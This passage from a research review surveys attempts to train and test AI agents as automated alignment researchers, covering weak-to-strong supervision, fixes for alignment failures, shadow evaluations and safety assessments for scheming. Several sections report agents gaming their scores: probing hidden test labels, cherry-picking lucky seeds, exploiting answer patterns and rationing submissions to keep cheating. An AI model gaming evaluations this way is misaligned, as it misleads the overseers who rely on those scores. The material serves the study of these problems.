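The human ideas had an advantage because they came from finished papers, whose authors could revise them as results came in, while the models had only one attempt. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what people learn by doing the research. A lack of detail about the earlier work is a less likely explanation, since giving two of the models summaries of the full papers did not make their ideas more like the human ones.

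Training with a reward model that compares ideas in pairs could cause mode collapse in addition to this narrowness. If combining two methods usually sounds reasonable, a policy could win most comparisons by always proposing such a combination.

### Which standards agree, and what each would teach

None of these studies scored the same ideas by all three standards, so the evidence on how well the standards agree is indirect. Tong and colleagues' test on peer-review scores showed that experts and citations agree on clear cases among finished papers. But reviewers and the researchers who cite a paper have seen its results. Experts rating an untested idea have no results to go on, and their ratings predict little about how the idea will turn out. The standards may therefore agree best after an idea has been tested, which is too late to help someone choose what to try.

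Training on expert preferences would teach a model to write proposals that experts like before anyone tests them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a reward based on expected effectiveness would have favoured the AI ideas by 1.17 points on average, although they finally scored 0.66 points below the human ones. Preferences that experts still hold after discussion should make a better reward, but 92 pairs are too few to train on. Baig and colleagues recommend TASTE mainly as a held-out test of whether other training methods improve judgement.

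Rewarding predicted citations would partly teach a model which topics are popular, and rewarding agreement with authors' plans could teach it to stay close to the current project. Both rewards might still help the model avoid obviously poor ideas.

Real results are the best standard for whether an idea works, but records of past research contain results only for the ideas that people tried. A model that learns from such records may also mistake choices forced by a laboratory's circumstances for good judgement. In an example from Air Street Press, a laboratory never uses a type of electron microscopy because it doesn't own the microscope, and a model trained on its decisions learns that the technique is rarely the right choice.

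The article proposes that laboratories should sometimes run their second-choice experiment too, and that experts should rank the options before the results arrive. This would produce fairer training data and measure how well expert judgement predicts results, but would be practical mainly for short experiments.

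## Does skill on scored tasks carry over to alignment research?

Training on scored experiments may make a model better at problems with measurable results but not at alignment research, where many of the hardest questions have no such results. The main studies of automated alignment research used prompted agents that had not been trained on the tasks, so they show how well current models do with and without a score, but not how much training would help.

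### Weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had their automated alignment researchers work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A general solution could also help developers train models on work that nobody can score reliably.

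In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75.

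Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. The two people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their results on the test data.

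One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It first asks the untrained student which response is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers response A, but the student gives A only a 30% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 80% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is

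(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so A remains the likelier answer. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 0.39 and the method favours B. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and the method then repeats the process with the student's new predictions.

### Cheating and new settings

The agents cheated in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted:

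- They found patterns in the data that gave away the answers. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest score and used it to train the next one.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score moved.
- When the task was to judge whether code was correct, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak teacher.

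Fixing the environment led to new kinds of cheating. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Testing on somewhat different data didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because the same patterns held in that data.

The agents' ideas also narrowed to a few of 11 families, such as self-training, unless each agent started from a different direction. Assigning different directions led to a higher final score.

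The researchers tested whether two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task also worked on mathematics and coding. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, probably because it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on coding.

They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, because the untrained model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels. In the formula above, if the student gives each response a 50% chance, the result depends only on the teacher's reliability, so the method keeps every label from a teacher that is right more than half the time. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for the model's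 preferences would have helped, but they did not test one.

They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. They also suggest training future agents on the agents' logs, which record the failed ideas and dead ends that published papers usually leave out. This would address a weakness of learning judgement from past research, but a developer would first have to remove the cheating from the logs, or the next agents might learn it.

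### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that existing tests can measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each problem, five prompted agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

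The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the geometric mean is

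(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34

If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest measure.

The researchers also took steps to prevent the kind of cheating seen earlier. Agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitor checked the code for benchmark data and for answers copied from a stronger model.

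Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never optimised. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise, which supports using several measures in training.

The researchers selected some of the leading methods by their results on the held-out benchmark, then ran two further tests on them. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation. Petri is the stronger test because it was not used to choose the methods.

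The agents also did better than 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't revise their methods after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

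Human guidance didn't improve the agents' work. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea went about as well as the 30 in which agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, unlike in the weak-to-strong study. All the agents in the newer study could read a survey of earlier methods, which may have given them enough starting points without human ideas. In a single comparison on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

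The fixes may have had harmful side effects that the tests missed. The target models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, which on their small test required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. This rate is low for agents working toward a higher score, although the monitor may have missed some cases.

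In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the final score came from Petri, whose audits Sonnet 5 had also used to guide its work. The result shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on a known measure, but the stronger model may still have problems that the audit doesn't detect.

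*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the paper with a more cautious title, warns that the results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that no program could score. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper, works on it without seeing the paper, and writes its own paper. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

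They used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them, which is related to alignment. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differs in kind from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the language model, and separate credits for experiments.

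The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

The agents struggled when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, often after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no good detector could exist and spent most of its remaining time supporting that claim. Neither agent started over with a fundamentally different approach, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

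The agents could get criticism from AI reviewers but used it poorly. One reviewer, a copy of the model that read only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents produce it, a developer could use their reviews as a reward. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. A developer would need to test them on good papers too. Even then, training could teach an agent to write papers that exploit the reviewers' weaknesses.

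The agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments to make their papers look better, and several times they dropped an attractive claim when the evidence went against it. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents found many ways to raise their scores by cheating. The difference suggests that a score can encourage cheating as well as good work, though the newer model may also have been more honest.

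Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this may have affected their choices. The researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model failed in similar ways, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Both models are older than the best ones now available.

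Larger studies suggest the same. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which 936 agents each published a study on topics such as the later training of language models. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each paper rated the agents' work above recent human preprints for rigour and clarity but below them for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

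In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents also chose their own questions. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

The gap may not last. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading researcher has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. It also cites a broader analysis, which found that models' taste in experiments has improved rapidly since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

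### Success rates inside OpenAI

Staff at AI companies give agents a wide range of research tasks, many of them less tidy than a benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company also gave rates for particular kinds of work. In the table below, those for answering technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT:

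| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar spread across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

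Ease of scoring doesn't fully explain these differences. Agents did worst at writing the code that runs a finished model, even though a program can test much of it. Tasks also differ in difficulty and length, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The 29% rate for building environments is especially relevant to alignment if Wen and colleagues are right that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck. The two kinds of work are closely related, and agents are still unreliable at building environments.

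OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea for both models.

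In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared such internal data with benchmark results. He calculated that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. An estimate based on benchmark scores would make that task length 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times the benchmark uses. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figures for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that success on scored tasks will fully carry over to a company's everyday research.

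### Why conceptual questions are the hardest case

An agent that studies personas can at least run experiments, but some alignment questions are mainly conceptual. One is what would count as good evidence that a model isn't scheming, that is, hiding its real goals while it waits for a chance to act on them. Experiments can inform the answer, but someone still has to decide which experiments matter and what they imply for a more capable model.

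Bowkis and colleagues focus on one such task, the "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, based on all the available research. The estimate must be well calibrated, so that about 99% of the systems judged 99% likely to be safe are safe. A developer can't check this against outcomes, because it will assess only a few systems, and a scheming system may look safe for a long time.

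Using more agents may not help much. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with the same weights or training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check an argument that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%, even though three favourable reviews look more convincing than one. The agents may also produce arguments that people can't evaluate.

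Capabilities research has an advantage here, because if an agent proposes a way to make a model more capable, a developer can train the model and measure the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that some alignment proposals are unsafe to verify this way. The decisive test of a plan for controlling a superintelligent system would be to build the system, and a failure might be impossible to undo. The essay therefore treats finding safe and fairly direct feedback as the central issue. It also raises the question of how much of what researchers learn from today's experiments applies to much more capable systems.

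Optimists can reply that many alignment questions are not like this. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because fixes can be tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible reviewer. Progress on such problems could make models more honest and better at helping people check difficult arguments. That would help conceptual research even if training on scored tasks did not improve a model's own conceptual judgement.

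Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that is hard to supervise. One is scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. The other is generalisation, where a model trains on tasks that people can check and applies what it has learned to tasks they can't. Training on scored experiments relies mostly on generalisation.

### What evidence of transfer would look like

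In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems generalise from tasks where people can evaluate the output well to tasks where they can't. To study this for research skill, a developer could train one copy of a model on scored experiments and give another copy the same amount of training on ordinary programming. Without the second copy, it would be hard to tell better research judgement from a general improvement in persistence or coding. Lorup's model, for instance, scored higher on a broader laboratory test mainly because it finished more of the questions.

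Both copies would then work on problems less and less like the training tasks. The easiest would be a new problem with a score. Lin and colleagues' policy passed a test of this kind when it improved an unfamiliar family of language models. Next would come experimental questions without a score, such as those in the shadow evaluations, and then conceptual questions. If the trained copy did better only on scored problems, a developer would have little reason to expect the training to help with conceptual research.

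Conceptual answers still need to be checked. Researchers could give the models safety arguments with hidden flaws and see whether they find them, or ask them disputed questions that experiments settled after the models' training data ended. TASTE could provide another comparison, though it measures which proposals researchers prefer, not which ones succeed.

Reviewers shouldn't know which copy of the model produced an answer. Some tasks should look as if nobody will grade them, because a model that has learned to please graders might work carefully only when it expects a review. The researchers should then look for mistakes the reviewers missed, in case training has made the model's work more persuasive but not more correct.

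Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing shadow evaluations. Suppose experts would accept 20% of papers from one copy and 40% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 80 papers from each copy. At $3,000 per paper, the language-model costs alone would be about $480,000. Finding enough experts with unpublished answers would probably be harder than paying for the computing.
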